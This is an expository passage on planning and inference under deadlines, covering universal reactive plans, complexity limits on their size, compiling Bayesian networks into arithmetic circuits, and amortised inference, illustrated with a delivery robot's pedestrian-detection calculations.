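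Blockhead is a good counterexample to the claim that handling many situations requires a large plan. But its 152 gates do not include the visual system, which has to find a block with a given label. Chapman's program gave that system direct access to the simulated blocks. Ginsberg had already complained that another researcher solved the fruitcake problem by adding sensors designed for it. Chapman's visual operations, except for reading labels, are more general than those sensors, but they still do part of the computation that the gate count was meant to measure.

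Schoppers (1994) later estimated, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, that a world of N blocks has about N^N states, but that his universal plans for it grow only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N³ is 729, while N^N is about 387 million. The plans stay small because they use variables, so a rule about "the block on top" covers whichever block is there.

Schoppers and Ginsberg disagreed less than their argument suggests. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, presented universal plans as a store of ready reactions that uses more space to reduce the average response time. Ginsberg did not deny that an agent can plan for all reasonably likely situations. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that cover every situation from stores that cover only some, and he thought only the complete plans were impractical.

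### What unlimited preparation cannot achieve

Neither Ginsberg's count nor Chapman's example settles whether compact plans exist for the problems that agents face. Jonsson and Backstrom gave a more rigorous answer in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996). They proved that some simple planning problems have no universal plan whose size and running time per action are both at most polynomial, even if the plan only has to reach the goal eventually whenever this is possible. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, does not collapse to one of its lower levels, which most complexity theorists believe.

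Their proof hides the satisfiability problem in the starting situation:

1. For n logical variables, list every possible clause of three terms. There are at most 8n³.
2. Create a planning problem in which the agent can set each variable to true or false once, and can tick off any clause that its settings satisfy. The goal is to have every clause ticked.
3. To test a particular formula, start with all the clauses that are not in it already ticked.

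The agent can reach the goal only if the formula is satisfiable, and it needs at most 8n³ + 2n actions. The actions and the goal are the same for every formula with n variables, so one universal plan would have to work for all of them. If that plan were small and fast to run, following it would decide satisfiability in polynomial time. This result holds however long the designer spends finding the plan, even if the method used is uncomputable.

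Dropping either limit makes a universal plan easy to construct. A complete table is fast but exponentially large, while a general planning program that finds a shortest plan at every step and carries out its first action is small but may be extremely slow. Jonsson and Backstrom add that the program must look for shortest plans, because otherwise it might never reach its goal. For example, it might plan to switch a light off and then open a door, switch the light off, then make a new plan to switch the light on and then open the door, and keep repeating this.

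### Compiling knowledge into circuits

Even when the general problem is hard, a designer can look for a compact circuit for a particular job. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) bases such a method on an unusual definition of knowledge. Part of a machine carries the information that a lane is empty, for example, if the lane is empty in every possible situation in which that part has its present value. The machine can know this without storing a sentence that states it or being able to derive one.

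In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe programming languages built on this definition. The designer writes a main goal and some rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, such as "to avoid a collision, brake unless the lane is known to be empty". A compiler turns these into a circuit from sensors to motors, so the reasoning about goals is done before the agent starts. According to *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, an overview page at the University of Oxford, the resulting machine manipulates no symbols and can act within a provable time limit. For example, if no path from a sensor to the brakes passes through more than 50 gates, and each gate takes a nanosecond, the signal reaches the brakes within 50 nanoseconds, whatever the sensor readings are.

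A circuit that meets the time limit may still have no suitable action. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge that a circuit cannot, in general, provide an action that leads to the goal in every situation. Their definition of information also requires certainty. When the robot's alarm is silent, there is still a 1.5 per cent chance that a pedestrian is in the lane, so the silence does not carry the information that the lane is empty. A robot with sensors like these needs a circuit that calculates with probabilities.

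### A circuit for the robot's model

*The Language of Search* (2011) describes knowledge compilation as converting knowledge from one formal language into another in which certain reasoning tasks are tractable. Most of this research concerns logic, but the same method can convert a Bayesian network into a probabilistic circuit, which consists of additions and multiplications.

For the robot's first network, let p stand for "pedestrian", g for "glare" and a for "alarm", with p′, g′ and a′ for their opposites. The circuit computes

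f = p × 0.1 × [g × 0.3 × (0.80a + 0.20a′) + g′ × 0.7 × (0.90a + 0.10a′)]

 + p′ × 0.9 × [g × 0.3 × (0.25a + 0.75a′) + g′ × 0.7 × (0.01a + 0.99a′)]

To enter the evidence, the robot sets each letter to 0 if the evidence rules out the value it stands for, and to 1 otherwise. After an alarm, a′ is 0 and the other letters are 1, so f is 0.1608, the probability of an alarm. Setting p′ to 0 as well gives 0.087, the probability of an alarm and a pedestrian together. Dividing 0.087 by 0.1608 gives 0.54, as before.

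| Evidence | f | f with p′ = 0 | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Alarm | 0.1608 | 0.0870 | 0.54 |
| Alarm and glare | 0.0915 | 0.0240 | 0.26 |
| No alarm | 0.8392 | 0.0130 | 0.015 |

Each evaluation takes 20 multiplications and 7 additions, whatever the evidence is. In general, the time is proportional to the size of the circuit, so a designer who has built one knows in advance whether it will meet the deadline. The designer also doesn't have to predict what the robot will observe, because a single circuit covers every possible set of evidence. With 30 variables, each "yes", "no" or unobserved, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ such sets.

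A circuit makes only some queries easy. If the robot takes the larger number wherever the circuit would add, the result is the probability of the most probable explanation, which is 0.0675 after an alarm. To find the more likely value for the pedestrian, the robot can sum inside the square brackets and compare the two lines. But it can't find the more likely value for glare this way, because it would have to sum over the pedestrian first, and this circuit combines the two values for the pedestrian last. The designer would need a second circuit with the variables in a different order, and for a larger model that circuit might be far bigger.

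*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in 2002) compares many of the languages that compilers can produce by how compactly each can express things and which queries and transformations it supports in polynomial time. Compactness can vary enormously. For example, a list of all the cases in which at least one of 30 sensors is on has more than a billion entries, while a diagram that checks the sensors one after another, and stops at the first that is on, needs only 30 decisions.

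Darwiche and Marquis required a language to allow, at least, a fast test of whether the stored knowledge implies a given "or" statement, such as "there is a pedestrian or glare". *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) examines a language that passes this test but judges it a poor choice, partly because it has no fast way to fix a variable at a known value, which an agent must do every time it observes something. *Compiling Possibilistic Networks* (2012) counts decomposable circuits among the most effective languages. In these circuits, the parts joined by an "and" never share a variable. The parts multiplied together in the robot's circuit don't share variables either, so the robot can sum over each part separately.

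However, the circuit may be exponentially large. Networks with low treewidth always have small circuits, but some other networks almost certainly don't. For example, a network can contain every possible clause, along with observed variables that switch clauses on and off, as in Jonsson and Backstrom's proof. A small circuit for that network would decide satisfiability for every formula with n variables.

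### Learning to answer quickly

Amortised inference also spreads the work of preparation over many queries, but uses training instead of compilation. The designer samples complete states from the world model and trains a neural network to predict the parts the robot would not observe from the parts it would. At the crossing, the robot feeds its readings into the network and gets an estimate after a fixed number of steps.

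Suppose an exact calculation takes 2 seconds, training a network takes ten hours, and the trained network answers a query in a millisecond. Training saves computing time after about 18,000 queries. For a robot that has a tenth of a second to decide, training is worthwhile from the first query, because the exact answer would always come too late.

Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman argued in 2014 that people also reuse their inferences. In their experiments, people who had just answered a simple question answered a more complex one faster if the simple one was part of it. Their first answer also helped predict their second. These findings support the view that people store and combine earlier results, which allows more flexible reuse than a fixed network does.

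A trained network is least reliable when the evidence is unfamiliar. For example, the warning light for the one-in-a-million brake fault almost never comes on unless the fault is present. If the designer trains the network on a million samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fault, in which case almost certainly none of them has the light on either. When the light does come on, the right probability of a fault is 0.999, but the network may return almost any number. It returns that number as quickly as it would a good estimate, and the robot gets no sign that the number is wrong.

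The designer can include more faults in the training samples, but only faults they have thought of. However it is trained, a network of moderate size and speed must be badly wrong for some evidence in some models, by the same reasoning as for circuits and again assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

### Does preparation only move the cost?

A common objection is that preparation moves the computation earlier without reducing it, and that it works only if someone has foreseen the question.

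Preparing answers in advance often takes more computation than waiting, but this seldom matters because time before a deadline is much scarcer than time in a laboratory or on an empty stretch of road. A robot that needs 0.15 seconds to choose an action could run its program twice as it approaches a crossing, once assuming the alarm will sound and once assuming it won't. It would finish in 0.3 seconds and could brake as soon as the alarm sounded. Preparing both answers takes twice as much computation as waiting for the reading, but the robot stops in time. However, if the decision depended on ten yes-or-no sensors, the robot would have to prepare for 1,024 cases, which would take more than two and a half minutes.

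The need for foresight is a serious limitation, though methods differ in how much they require. A table is useless in any situation its designer left out, and a trained network is unreliable in situations unlike those it was trained on. A circuit requires the designer to anticipate only the relevant variables and the connections between them, but it can't account for a variable that was left out. If winter comes and the probability of glare rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the designer can change two numbers in the robot's circuit, and the probability it computes for a pedestrian after an alarm falls from 0.54 to 0.31.

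Ginsberg illustrates this with someone trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a few attempts, the person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is. It is hard to imagine a designer anticipating all these possibilities. The person can work out what to do because the situation leaves time to think.

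An agent with prepared answers still needs a slower, more general method and a way to recognise when to use it. Ginsberg argues that the only effective way is to mark the situations in which the prepared plan is poor, so that the agent starts planning when it reaches one. Someone must still have identified those situations beforehand. And if the agent has only a tenth of a second to act, the planner will probably not finish in time.

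Prepared answers can replace "do nothing" as the fallback action when a calculation might miss its deadline. The delivery robot can store the rule "brake if the alarm sounds, otherwise drive on" and keep it ready while the full calculation runs. The robot uses the calculation's result if it arrives before the deadline and otherwise follows the stored rule, which does much better than always driving on.
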